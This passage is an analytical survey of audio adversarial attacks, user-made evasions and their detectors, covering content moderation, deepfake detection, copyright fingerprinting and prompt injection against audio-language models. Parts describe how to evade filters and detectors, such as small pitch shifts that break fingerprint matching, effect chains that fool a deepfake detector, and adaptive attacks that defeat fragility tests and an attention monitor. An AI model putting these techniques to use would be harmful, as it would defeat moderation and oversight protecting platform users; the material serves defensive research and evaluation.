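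All this is weak evidence that nobody uses gradient attacks, though it does make them look unattractive. An incident database contains only what people noticed, and a successful hidden perturbation is hard to notice. The phishing sample has a similar gap because it consists of pages that the detector classified with low confidence, whereas a strong gradient attack could make it classify a page as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues concede the point near the end of their slides, answering their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Later papers repeat the claim without adding evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it to argue that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions.

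None of these cases involves sound, though the sped-up songs and pitch-shifted chants on video platforms fit the same pattern. The argument about effort is also weaker for a classifier whose weights anyone can download, such as Roblox's. If one skilled person shared a universal perturbation that transferred to the platform's own model, other players would need no more skill to use it than to use a voice changer.

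### Errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues argue that the errors caused by small computed perturbations and the errors on noisy inputs belong to the same set. This is a reason to doubt that users' tricks and computed perturbations exploit unrelated weaknesses, so the research on gradients may matter even to a platform that faces only users.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two answers is flat. Suppose someone adds random noise of typical size σ to every sample, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original to the nearest error is then

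d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The formula does not include the number of audio samples because only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its typical size is σ however long the recording is.

The noise as a whole is far larger, with a length of σ × √16,000, or about 126σ, for one second of speech. The nearest error is therefore 54 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy, a difference of 35 dB. If hiss at an SNR of 10 dB fools a linear classifier once in a hundred tries, some particular change at 45 dB fools it every time. This repeats the square-root calculation, but starts from an error rate that anyone can measure by adding noise.

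The formula also shows why such errors are hard to remove. Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers. For each picture, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. Training on noisy pictures moved the errors found by PGD further away, and adversarial training made the models better at handling noise, as one would expect if both kinds of error share a cause.

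The formula can be far off for individual pictures. For one photograph of a panda, it predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle".

The researchers also apply a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of noisy inputs are errors, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No boundary shape does better than a flat one. The theorem applies only to inputs that already contain noise, not to clean recordings.

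For audio, the larger difficulty is that the edits people use are not random noise. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AssemblyAI missed none of the abusive clips with added noise but 75% of the ring-modulated ones. Good performance on hiss is evidently a poor guide to performance on an effect that shifts every frequency in the voice. Ford and colleagues connect tiny computed changes with ordinary background noise, but extending their argument to reverb or sound-alike words would require new evidence.

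Their conclusions are also compatible with those of Apruzzese and colleagues. People who never compute a gradient may still lose messages to noise that falls in the same region of errors. The disagreement is over priorities, and it depends on how much resistance to computed perturbations also helps a model against everything else.

### The kinds side by side

Searched edits fall between computed perturbations and users' tricks. Someone finds them by trying many everyday audio effects against the model and keeping the ones that fool it. The table compares the three.

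| | Computed perturbation | Searched edit | User-made evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information used about the model | Gradients, or outputs from many queries, sometimes on a substitute model | Scores or decisions | Hearsay and past experience of the filter |
| Number of tries | Often 50 to 5,000 steps per clip | Dozens to thousands | One or a few |
| Shape of the change | Usually a separate adjustment to every sample | Everyday effects in a chosen order and strength | One effect, or different words |
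| Audibility | From almost inaudible to café noise | Usually audible | Usually obvious |
| Transfer to other models | Often high between related models, lower elsewhere | Little tested | Varies greatly with the edit and the system |
| Fragility | Weak noise, compression or playback can break it | Probably low, because exact sample values don't matter | Low, for the same reason |
| Cost | Programming skill, computing time and usually a model to inspect | A script and many queries | A free app, or nothing |

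Only the first row of the table separates adversarial examples from user-made evasions by definition. The other rows describe tendencies, and these have exceptions. For example, Liao and colleagues computed their vocoder attack from gradients, but it changed the whole voice and still worked when played through a loudspeaker. Listeners also may not notice when a user shifts the pitch by one semitone.

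Intent doesn't distinguish adversarial examples from user-made evasions, because it doesn't show whether anyone searched against the model. A player who alters an insult by hand and a programmer who runs a program to find changes that fool the classifier both want the insult to get through. Researchers who run the same program usually want to repair the classifier, and someone who likes sounding like a robot may not be thinking about moderation at all. Knowing the intent does help to tell an evasion from an ordinary error.

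Identical recordings can have different origins. A cheap microphone may weaken the high frequencies, a player may turn them down because of a rumour, and a program may turn them down by following a gradient. If all three reduce the same frequencies by the same amount, the classifier receives the same input.

### The same filters with and without a gradient

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues built an attack from filters. Each filter multiplies every frequency band of the mel spectrogram by its own fixed number for the whole clip, much as a microphone or a room favours some pitches over others. With a limit of ε, every multiplier must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

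The attack starts with every multiplier at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged. It calculates the gradient for every cell of the spectrogram, adds up the values along each band, and moves that band's multiplier a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the steps run out. Of the two classifiers, PaSST has 128 bands and CNN14 has 64, so the attack adjusts at most 128 numbers, compared with 16,000 for one second of ordinary samples.

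Dettmer and colleagues compared the gradient search with a random search among the same filters under the same limit. They trained both classifiers on everyday sounds, spoken commands and notes from musical instruments, five times for each combination of classifier and sound type. The gradient search found significantly more errors in five of the six combinations. For CNN14 on musical notes, they could not show that it did better than random search.

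The two searches differ only in how they choose a filter, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The gradient helps, but its possible advantage is smaller than in an attack on the waveform. By the square-root calculation, changing 128 numbers in line with the gradient can have at most 11 times the effect of changing them at random, compared with 126 times for the waveform. Someone without access to the model's internals is therefore at less of a disadvantage when searching among everyday edits than when searching among changes to individual samples.

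The results are less informative about intelligibility. The highest limit, ε = 1, allows a filter to set every band to zero and leave silence, which no classifier could label correctly, although neither search reliably found that solution. Dettmer and colleagues posted example clips and consider the changes hard to notice at small limits, but they did not run a listening test and recommend one like Vadillo and Santana's.

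*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that the methods may differ little in practice. Its main attack uses gradients to pick promising changes to a file, tries a number of them and keeps the best. To represent attackers who don't compute gradients, the paper uses the same procedure but picks the candidates at random, which makes the search less efficient.

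### Searching through ways of speaking

In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) searched for adversarial examples by varying prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, which already varies a lot in everyday life. In three recordings of an actor saying "will you tell me why", "tell" lasted 167 milliseconds in an angry voice, 186 in a happy one and 225 in a sad one.

SMACK uses a speech generator that takes the original recording and a list of numbers that control the prosody. A genetic algorithm keeps the most promising lists, combines them and changes them at random. These changes include insertions and deletions, because longer sentences need longer lists. A second stage estimates a gradient from the target's outputs and uses it to refine the result. To guide the search, the program also measures how similar the recogniser's transcript sounds to the sentence the attacker wants.

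The attacker has no access to the target's internal workings. The attack program receives only the transcript from a speech recogniser, or a decision and a confidence score from a speaker recognition system. Yu and colleagues attacked five speech recognisers and two speaker recognition systems, including three commercial products. On average, the attack succeeded in 84.9% of cases against the speech recognisers and 99.2% against the speaker recognition systems.

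In a listening study, most of the 168 participants found the altered speech more natural than the output of two conventional attacks that add noise. That helps an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, but the ratings don't measure intelligibility.

Van Bemmel and colleagues' happy speaker also changed his prosody, but without using the model. Both changes can sound like ordinary speech, and a listener would have no obvious way to tell which came from a search. The results differ in precision. The speaker fairly often got a classifier to label him as a woman, while SMACK could steer a recogniser towards a particular sentence.

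### Proteus and the reverb that turned speech "fake"

In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) searched through ordinary sound processing. They work at Resemble AI and tested the deepfake detector that the company sells, which scores speech from 0 (genuine) to 1 (synthetic).

Proteus has 35 types of edit, including MP3 compression, background noise, reverb, automatic volume control and simulated internet calls, with about 110 variants once different settings are counted. Edits can be chained in sequence, and even three-step chains allow 110³, or about 1.3 million, combinations. Proteus therefore tries each edit on its own first, keeps those that shift the score most, and adds a further edit only to these.

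A chain of edits must pass two quality checks before it reaches the detector. Whisper transcribes the clip before and after editing, and the word error rate between the two transcripts must be below 15%. A second program compares the two voices and must give them a similarity score above 0.80.

Müller and colleagues ran the search on eight clips, four genuine and four synthetic. It produced 17,405 chains of two or three edits, of which 4,847 passed the gate, meaning they left the speech usable by these measures. Most of those 4,847 may not have changed the detector's verdict.

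The strongest two-step chain added synthetic reverb to a genuine clip and then compressed it with Opus, a common format for internet calls. The reverb raised the clip's score by 0.78, and the compression added another 0.21. In another chain, automatic volume control raised the score by only 0.13, but MP3 compression after it added 0.51. Testing each edit alone would miss such combinations.

The 100 chains with the largest effects all pushed the detector towards labelling genuine speech as fake. This kind of failure would help someone who wants to discredit a real recording. It could also happen without an attacker, since people make internet calls from rooms that echo. Müller and colleagues suspect that the detector confuses ordinary degradation with the glitches of older speech generators, but they say the reason remains an open question.

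With only four genuine clips, the top 100 chains could all come from one or two unusually vulnerable recordings, so the imbalance may not hold for speech in general. No listeners took part, and Whisper's transcripts are an imperfect substitute for human ones. The company also chose the clips, withheld the exact settings and could query its detector as often as it liked. An outsider would have a harder time finding such chains, and a competitor's detector might fail on quite different ones.

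### Keeping the best of 50 tries

A search can make a rarely successful edit look powerful. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an edit works 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance that at least one will work. The chance is higher because the attacker can keep one success and discard the other 49 results, even though the model is no weaker than before.

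Real tries are not independent, because they share the same words, voice and model. If a classifier easily recognises a slur at one MP3 setting, it will probably do so at the next setting too. The table shows three ways a single try could succeed 5% of the time on average.

| How vulnerable the clips are | Clips that get through within 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Every clip has a 5% chance on each try | 92% |
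| Half the clips have a 10% chance on each try, the others none | 50% |
| One clip in 20 gets through with any edit, the others with none | 5% |

In the last case, searching gives no advantage. A guided search can also do better than independent tries, because it builds on edits that have already moved the score, as Proteus does. The success rate of a search therefore can't be calculated from the success rate of one edit and has to be measured by running the search.

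Success on one clip also doesn't show how well an edit works in general, since an edit chosen because it got one clip through may have only a 5% chance on the next. A lucky combination is enough for a person uploading one particular file, but players who pass a tip to their friends need something that works on most recordings. To compare an attack with users' edits, an evaluator has to know how many tries each had, which is partly why Wang and colleagues' comparison is hard to interpret.

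A player who tests 50 effects in live voice chat by repeating an insult could also collect dozens of violations before finding an effect that evades the classifier, and would say the insult slightly differently each time. With a downloaded copy of the classifier, the same player could run all 50 tests at home on one recording.

### Deepfake detectors under edits and optimised noise

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) tested ordinary edits and gradient attacks on the same twelve detectors and five collections of speech. It reports the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

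| Change to the sound | Average AUC, six waveform detectors | Average AUC, six spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter (smoothing) | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Coarser sample values | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Ordinary edits mostly brought the detectors close to guessing. An edit that blurs the traces of synthesis removes information the detector needs, so it ranks clips more or less at random. PGD made the waveform detectors perform far worse than guessing, and they ranked the fake above the genuine clip only 9% of the time. An attack needs information about the model to reverse the ranking this consistently, and PGD gets it from the gradient.

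The difference is less clear for the spectrogram detectors, where coarser sample values hurt detection almost as much as either gradient attack. Also, not every gradient attack beats every edit. Two attacks that look for the smallest sufficient change left the waveform detectors with average AUCs of 0.51 and 0.55, close to the 0.52 for random noise. These attacks stop soon after they cross the decision boundary, which may explain why they didn't reverse the detectors' ranking. Smoothing the audio raised one detector's AUC from 0.83 to 0.91.

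The benchmark provides little information about how the clips sounded, because Uddin and colleagues measured quality mostly at the mildest settings, such as a pitch shift of one semitone and an FGSM change of 0.001. The pitch shifts go up to an octave and the FGSM changes up to 0.2 per sample. A change of 0.2 has four times the power of speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1.

They also used only two measures, the average squared difference between the samples and a similarity score from image research. They consider a squared difference below 0.01 small, but speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1 has an average power of 0.01. The results therefore only weakly support the conclusion that gradient attacks preserve quality better than edits, and some of the worst results may come from unusable clips.

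### Copyright matching in 2019 and 2026

Attacks on copyright matching allow a more direct comparison between computed and random noise. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) attacked YouTube's matching system and AudioTag, a music recognition service, without access to the internals of either. They built a substitute from the published method behind the Shazam app, which identifies a song by the loudest points in its spectrogram. Then they computed changes that moved those points and uploaded the altered audio.

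Moving a peak by the smallest possible step fools the substitute model but rarely transfers to other systems, so the attack had to move each peak out of its whole neighbourhood. A second version also pushed the peaks towards those of another song, which made the result sound more like a remix than noise.

On 30-second extracts from two hit songs, the computed changes got past both YouTube and AudioTag. Random noise needed a peak about three times as high to get past YouTube (0.32 compared with 0.10) and four times as high to get past AudioTag (0.12 compared with 0.03). This 10 to 12 dB advantage is far below the 42 dB that a perfectly aligned change could reach on one second of sound in a linear model. Much of the potential advantage was probably lost because the substitute differed from the real systems.

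The changes that fooled YouTube were quite noticeable, although the researchers report that the songs were still immediately recognisable. Two songs are a small sample, and both services have had seven years to change, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Saadatpanah and colleagues also didn't compare their noise with a simple change of pitch.

In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both adversarial examples and user-made evasions on audio fingerprints, compact summaries that a service can look up in a register of known recordings. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to compute noise that made CLAP, a model that links sounds with descriptions, miss all 60 tracks they tried. The noise was very quiet, with a median signal-to-noise ratio of 43 dB in the mildest setting.

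The same noise hardly affected fingerprints designed to recognise particular recordings. Chromaprint, a widely used open tool, still matched every track at every noise level. Two others, audfprint and the ISCC Audio-Code, failed to match 12% and 27% of the tracks at the loudest noise level, about 20 dB. The researchers attribute those failures to the noise itself rather than to the attack's design.

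They then searched for the smallest pitch change that would break each match. For a typical track, a quarter of a semitone was enough for all three tools. This raises every frequency by about 1.5%, and it was the smallest step in the search, so an even smaller shift might work. Changing the tempo by 2% to 5% also broke the typical match. CLAP needed a shift of two semitones because it responds to the kind of sound, not the exact recording.

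Noise computed against CLAP did not transfer to Chromaprint, but Kazempourradi and colleagues did not compute an audio attack against Chromaprint itself. Saadatpanah and colleagues had already shown that a program can compute gradients through a similar kind of fingerprint. But an uploader would have no reason to compute such an attack when a quarter-semitone shift works. The uploaders in Plazak's collection typically shifted the pitch by at least a whole semitone, four times the shift needed to evade these open tools, though YouTube's own system may tolerate larger shifts.

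The quarter-semitone shift is a searched edit because the researchers found it by search. Anyone who reads their result can apply the same shift in a free audio editor without querying a classifier, and uploading that audio would be a user-made evasion.

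## How can one tell which kind of failure a single clip is?

A quarter-semitone pitch shift can come from a search for edits that fool the classifier or from a user trying to evade it, so an evaluator can't always tell which from the recording alone and may need other evidence.

### The clip, the original and the account's history

An evaluator who has only the clip can recognise some everyday effects, such as ring modulation, and test how easily the classifier's answer changes. Neither check shows why someone altered the sound, and an answer that changes easily doesn't show that anyone altered it.

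An evaluator who has the original recording can do a much stronger test. The evaluator first runs the classifier on the original. If the classifier misses that too, the alteration did not cause the failure, even if the speaker meant it to. If the classifier catches the original, the evaluator can try to recreate the altered clip with ordinary effects, such as a pitch shift or an equaliser setting. An effect that reproduces the clip would explain the failure without any computed perturbation.

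If the difference is a faint noise that no ordinary effect explains, the evaluator can add perhaps 100 random noises with the same loudness and balance of frequencies to the original, one at a time, and compare their effects on the classifier with that of the faint noise. In the linear example, the aligned change had more than 100 times the effect of random noise with the same power. A gap close to that size is strong evidence that somebody computed the change. But originals are hard to get, because a person who speaks live through a voice changer leaves only the altered version, and an attacker has no reason to hand over a clean one.

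An account's upload and query history can reveal the search itself. Forty uploads of one recording in an hour, each with slightly different settings, suggest a searched edit or a black-box attack. A player who switches on a voice changer right after being blocked is more likely to be trying a user-made evasion. An empty history doesn't rule out a search, because anyone can download Roblox's classifier and run the search at home. The published detectors described below use only the clip and the model.

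### Disturbing the clip and classifying it again

Many detectors rely on computed perturbations being fragile. For example, adding weak random noise stopped Carlini and Wagner's finely tuned changes from working. A detector can therefore classify a clip, disturb it slightly, classify it again and flag it if the answer changes. Most of this research dates from 2018 to 2024, so its detection rates describe older models and attacks.

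*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) tested the idea on a model that recognises ten spoken commands, using adversarial clips made with a genetic algorithm. The researchers disturbed each clip in six ways: four kinds of compression, a filter that removed very low and very high frequencies, and a combination of stereo panning and a 1% increase in length. Compression with Speex, a format designed for speech, was the best single test. It caught 88.5% of the adversarial clips, and 93.7% of its flags were correct. The filter caught only 40.6%. The best combination flagged a clip if at least two of the six disturbances changed its label. It caught 91.2% of the adversarial clips, and 93.5% of its flags were correct.

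In *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) used the same model and attack but measured how much noise it took to change the label. They raised the noise in steps, first across all frequencies and then in each of four bands 2,000 Hz wide. Adversarial clips usually changed label at a lower noise level than harmless ones. A set of decision trees using all five measurements detected adversarial clips with 91.8% precision and 93.5% recall.

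For speech recognisers, the detector can compare a clip's transcripts from before and after a disturbance. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) flagged a clip if the two differed in too many characters. In one of its recordings, a speaker said "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about", but the altered version made DeepSpeech output "browse to evil dot com". After the researchers rounded each sample of the altered version to 6 bits, DeepSpeech produced almost the original sentence.

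Hussain and colleagues tried five disturbances:

- rounding the samples,
- lowering the sampling rate and restoring it,
- reducing the lowest and highest frequencies,
- rebuilding the sound from a mel spectrogram,
- rebuilding it with linear predictive coding (LPC), a simple model of the human vocal tract.

They tested these on 100 recordings and four attacks. The AUC for telling adversarial clips from harmless ones was between 0.93 and 1.00 for attacks that aimed at a chosen sentence, and lower, between 0.91 and 0.97, for a universal perturbation that only garbled the transcript. The researchers explain that such an attack moves the output less far from the original, so the disturbance has less to undo. The lower figures are probably the better guide for moderation, because someone hiding an insult from a filter needs only a wrong answer, not a chosen sentence.

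Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *FraudWhistler*, a detector for systems that recognise speakers. They disturbed each recording in six ways, including added noise, reverb and compression, and measured how far the recogniser's scores moved. They trained a simple model on these measurements from 700 harmless clips, without showing it any attacks, so that it learned how much the scores normally move. It flagged 86% to 94% of adversarial clips from five kinds of attack, and 6% to 7% of harmless ones. The headline accuracy of 98.7% is higher because it also counts attacks that failed to fool the recogniser. In the same tests, WaveGuard caught only 69% to 86% of the adversarial clips, so its near-perfect results on speech recognition did not carry over to speaker recognition.

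### Ordinary errors are fragile too

Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita also found that the command recogniser had correctly classified only 40.4% of the harmless clips that their detector wrongly flagged, compared with 92.7% of those it did not flag. Instability is therefore a sign of ordinary errors as well as attacks.

This is probably because both kinds of clip lie close to a boundary between two answers. If a model narrowly mistakes a mumbled "go" for "no", a little compression may change its answer, just as it would for a clip with a computed perturbation. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument that small computed changes and random noise lead to the same set of errors.

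The published percentages imply that the detector wrongly flagged 57 harmless clips, of which the recogniser classified 23 correctly and 34 incorrectly. The sample is small, but the recogniser's true accuracy on such clips is probably no higher than about 53%, far below 92.7%. The recogniser also misclassified about 60 harmless clips that the detector did not flag. The detector therefore flagged more than a third of the ordinary errors, but only about 3% of the harmless clips that the recogniser got right.

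Anyone diagnosing a failure starts with a clip that the model got wrong, so the rate that matters is the one for ordinary errors. The usual way to express the strength of a test result is to divide how often it occurs in one group by how often it occurs in the other:

strength of a flag = share of adversarial clips flagged ÷ share of other clips flagged

The detector flagged 91.2% of adversarial clips, 6.3% of all harmless clips and about 35% of ordinary errors. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 14 when the alternative is any harmless clip, but by only 2.6 when the alternative is an ordinary error. If one failure in ten is adversarial, a flag raises the probability of an attack from 10% to about 22%. The absence of a flag is stronger evidence, because it divides the odds by about seven and lowers the probability to below 2%. That holds only if the attacker did not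 prepare for the test.

Neither outcome shows whether a user altered the clip to evade the classifier. A ring-modulated insult might score 0.02 for abuse and stay there after compression, or score 0.45 and then cross the threshold. These experiments did not include users' tricks, so they don't show how often either case occurs.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A platform that screens every clip has a different problem, because almost all of its clips are harmless. The share of flags that are correct depends on the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the share π of clips that are adversarial:

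precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Noise flooding was tested on 856 adversarial clips and 900 harmless ones, with a precision of 91.8% and a recall of 93.5%. The adversarial group was smaller because Rajaratnam and Kalita left out attacks that failed to change the label. These figures imply about 800 correct flags and about 71 false ones, for a false-positive rate of about 7.9%. With equal numbers of adversarial and harmless clips, the same precision and recall would imply a rate of 8.4%.

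If 100 out of 100,000 clips are adversarial, the detector catches about 94 of them but also flags about 7,900 harmless clips. Only about 1.2% of its flags are correct.

The false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half the flags to be correct, and most of these studies are too small to measure a rate that low. If a detector makes no mistakes on 100 harmless clips, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 harmless clips with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

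*MDD* (2025), a detector for speaker verification, addresses the problem more directly. It cleans each recording with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and measures how much the verification score changes. It sets the threshold for a suspicious change using only harmless clips, aiming for a false-positive rate that the operator chooses. *NCCR* (2025) also looks for a large change in score, but it rebuilds the recording with a vocoder. MDD's threshold limits false alarms on typical speech but not on harmless clips that the system gets wrong, which may be a small part of the harmless set and may react quite differently to cleaning.

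### Looking inside the model

An evaluator with access to the model's internals can look for fragility without altering the sound. At each step a speech recogniser gives every possible character a raw score, called a logit, and a decoder turns these scores into text. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim, 2021) reports that the gap between the highest score and the next is usually smaller in adversarial clips than in harmless ones. Its method adds random noise to the scores and checks whether the transcript changes. This needs only one pass through the network, so it takes less computation than most of the tests above.

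On DeepSpeech, the method caught all 500 clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and wrongly flagged none of 500 harmless ones. For attacks played through a loudspeaker, it caught 98.6% and wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless clips. But the harmless clips came from audiobooks, which are much clearer than most voice chat. Mumbled speech could also narrow the gap between the highest-scoring characters.

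Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, came closer to testing this. They measured how uncertain a recogniser is at each step, for example by its entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the possible characters or word pieces. If the recogniser gives one character 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06, while an even split between two characters gives 0.69. The detector also compares neighbouring steps, because the probabilities normally change gradually as a person speaks.

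Pizarro and colleagues tested their detector on seven combinations of recogniser and language, with 100 harmless and 100 adversarial clips for each attack. Its average AUC was 99% against clean speech and 97% against noisy speech. Depending on the recogniser, 30% to 72% of the noisy clips produced at least one wrong word, so ordinary errors were common, and the detector still separated most of them from attacks. This is the best evidence here that ordinary errors are a manageable confounder, at least for attacks that replace a whole sentence. It's less clear that the method would work for a classifier like Roblox's, which outputs a handful of scores per clip instead of a long series of probabilities. The errors in the test could also be as small as a single wrong word, which is much milder than a missed insult.

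Another approach is to look for unusual activations (the values a network computes in its inner layers). Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020, *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*) recorded the activations of several hundred clean clips as a baseline, then counted how many of a new clip's activations were unusually high. Out of 4,000 activations, about 200 should fall in the top 5% of the baseline by chance, so 400 would be suspicious. The program tries many cut-offs besides 5% and keeps the one at which the clip looks most anomalous.

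The best layer of DeepSpeech gave an AUC of 0.97 on one dataset and 0.98 on another. The best layer tested in Lingvo gave only 0.755. Some layers of DeepSpeech were far below 0.5, which means the method rated adversarial clips as less unusual than clean ones. The method needs no examples of attacks to calculate its score, but the evaluator needs some to choose a layer.

A recogniser's transcript of the first part of a recording can also be compared with the start of its full transcript, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) did in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. In ordinary speech the two should nearly match. A computed perturbation is built to work on the whole recording, so cutting the recording short may spoil the attacker's sentence. The comparison detected attacks with an AUC of about 0.93 on audiobooks and 0.94 on Common Voice.

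This test is unreliable on short clips. When Park and colleagues repeated it on harmless recordings that averaged 2.2 seconds, it wrongly flagged 20% to 23% of them, compared with about 1% of recordings that averaged 4.6 seconds. The test also cannot simply use an abuse score in place of a transcript. The first half of "Get lost, you worthless idiot" contains no insult, so a good classifier should change its answer when given the rest.

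### Attackers who prepare for the test

Yang and colleagues tried to get past their own detector with adaptive attacks and failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a stronger attack on the same detector. The attacker optimised the perturbation to produce consistent transcripts for several cutting points at once. According to Hussain and colleagues, this fooled the detector every time and needed very little extra noise.

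Hussain and colleagues attacked WaveGuard similarly, by searching for a change that produced the same chosen sentence before and after the disturbance. The table compares an attack that ignores the detector with one that accounts for it. The loudness figures compare the peak of the change with the peak of the speech. Without a detector, the attack needed a change 45 dB below the speech.

| Disturbance | AUC, attack ignores detector | AUC, adaptive attack | Loudness of the adaptive change |
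|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | −44 dB |
| Rounding the samples | 0.99 | 0.11 | −37 dB |
| Lowering the sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | −33 dB |
| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | −29 dB |
| The same, with a louder attack | | 0.48 | −15 dB |
| Rebuilding with LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | −29 dB |
| The same, with a louder attack | | 0.21 | −17 dB |

An AUC of 0.11 means that the adversarial clips were usually more stable than the harmless ones, so a detector that treats stable clips as harmless would miss them. The two methods that rebuild the sound withstood attack for much longer, and the researchers conclude that an attacker can beat them only with clearly audible noise. That requirement does little to hinder an attacker in voice chat, where the change can be audible.

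The FraudWhistler study found the same reversal. Adaptive examples gave steadier outputs than harmless clips under seven of the 15 disturbances it compared, including pitch shifts and smoothing. Added white noise separated the two best. The finished detector left out those seven disturbances, but adaptive attacks still succeeded about 75% of the time when they were loud enough to bring the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) just below 15 dB.

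The researchers argue that people would notice such noise, and they report a worst case of 84% accuracy at the volume where listeners and the detector do equally well. The listening test only weakly supports their argument, because all 60 clips that the 31 volunteers judged were adversarial. A volunteer who answered "adversarial" every time would have scored 100%.

Attacks designed to evade DistriBlock needed more noise. Attacks that ignored the detector had an average SNR of 15 to 32 dB, measured over short slices of the recording. Adaptive attacks had between −12 and 4 dB, so the noise was often as powerful as the speech. At those levels people may struggle to make out the words, in which case the attack no longer produces a failure on intelligible sound.

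The same trade-off appears in newer systems. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tests a detector that monitors how an audio-language model distributes its attention over its input. An attacker who knew about the detector and steered the attention less strongly reduced the detector's recall to 0.69 and its precision to 0.90, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 0.10.

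The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still lists the comparison of part and whole among the defences for speech recognisers, along with cross-checking by several models. Cross-checking works if an attack fools only one model, but it would do little against Zhang and colleagues' perturbation, which raised the error rates of all nine recognisers they tried.

Edits found by search can defeat fragility tests without using gradients. Whoever runs the search can compress every successful candidate and keep only those that still fool the classifier. Some everyday edits may pass without this step. The strongest two-step chain that Müller and colleagues found ended with Opus compression, one of the disturbances that Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita used to expose attacks.

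Having more candidate edits also helps the attacker evade detection. If a detector caught 93.5% of successful edits and the attacker had 50 to choose from, at least one would get past it 97% of the time if the results were independent. None of these studies tested its detector on edits found by search, so the real rate is unknown.

### Traces that listeners miss

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that researchers have paid too much attention to whether people can hear an attack. A bank that identifies callers by voice can also examine the recording and the intermediate steps of its own processing, where a change that nobody hears may be obvious. Conversely, an attacker doesn't need to make the change inaudible, because a little noise on a phone line is normal. The clip only has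 to sound like something a real caller might have sent.

Equipment that samples sound 16,000 times a second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, but its filters normally weaken everything above about 7,000 Hz. People are also less sensitive to sound in that range, so one earlier attack hid its changes there. Unusual energy between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz is therefore suspicious even if the clip sounds clean. Travers and colleagues tested this by removing that band from clips altered by a long attack. A speaker recogniser correctly identified 31.3% of the clips with the band present and 79.3% with it removed, so much of the harmful change was in a range that should contain little speech.

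Another check looks for symmetry in the clip's full frequency spectrum. Any real recording has this symmetry, and attacks that alter the spectrogram directly usually break it. The check takes one line of code, but it is useful only where an attacker can insert data partway through the processing, which a player speaking into a microphone can't do.

Attackers can adapt to these checks as well. Travers and colleagues built an attack that limited changes to both the waveform and the spectrogram. For the same drop in the recogniser's performance, it halved the change to the spectrogram but made the change to the waveform 25% larger. This required full knowledge of the processing steps, and the attack was less effective without it.

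Their listening test also shows why sounding strange is poor evidence of an attack. After six training examples, online listeners labeled clips as normal or abnormal. The 119 people who passed the checks labeled a song with a hidden command abnormal in 93.7% of cases. They also labeled noisy, harmless speech abnormal in 46.2% of cases, though the test included only two such recordings.

### A decision sequence

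An evaluator can work through six steps, starting with evidence that can determine which kind of failure a clip is. Fragility tests should come late because they rarely determine this.

1. Confirm the failure. Listeners who don't know the expected words should be able to understand the clip, and they should agree on a label that differs from the classifier's. If they can't, the clip isn't an intelligible failure, and its cause is a separate matter.

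2. Check the account's history. A run of near-identical uploads or queries with changing settings supports a search. If the settings belong to everyday effects, the clip is probably a searched edit, and if the versions differ only in faint noise, it is probably a computed perturbation. No such record means only that any search happened elsewhere.

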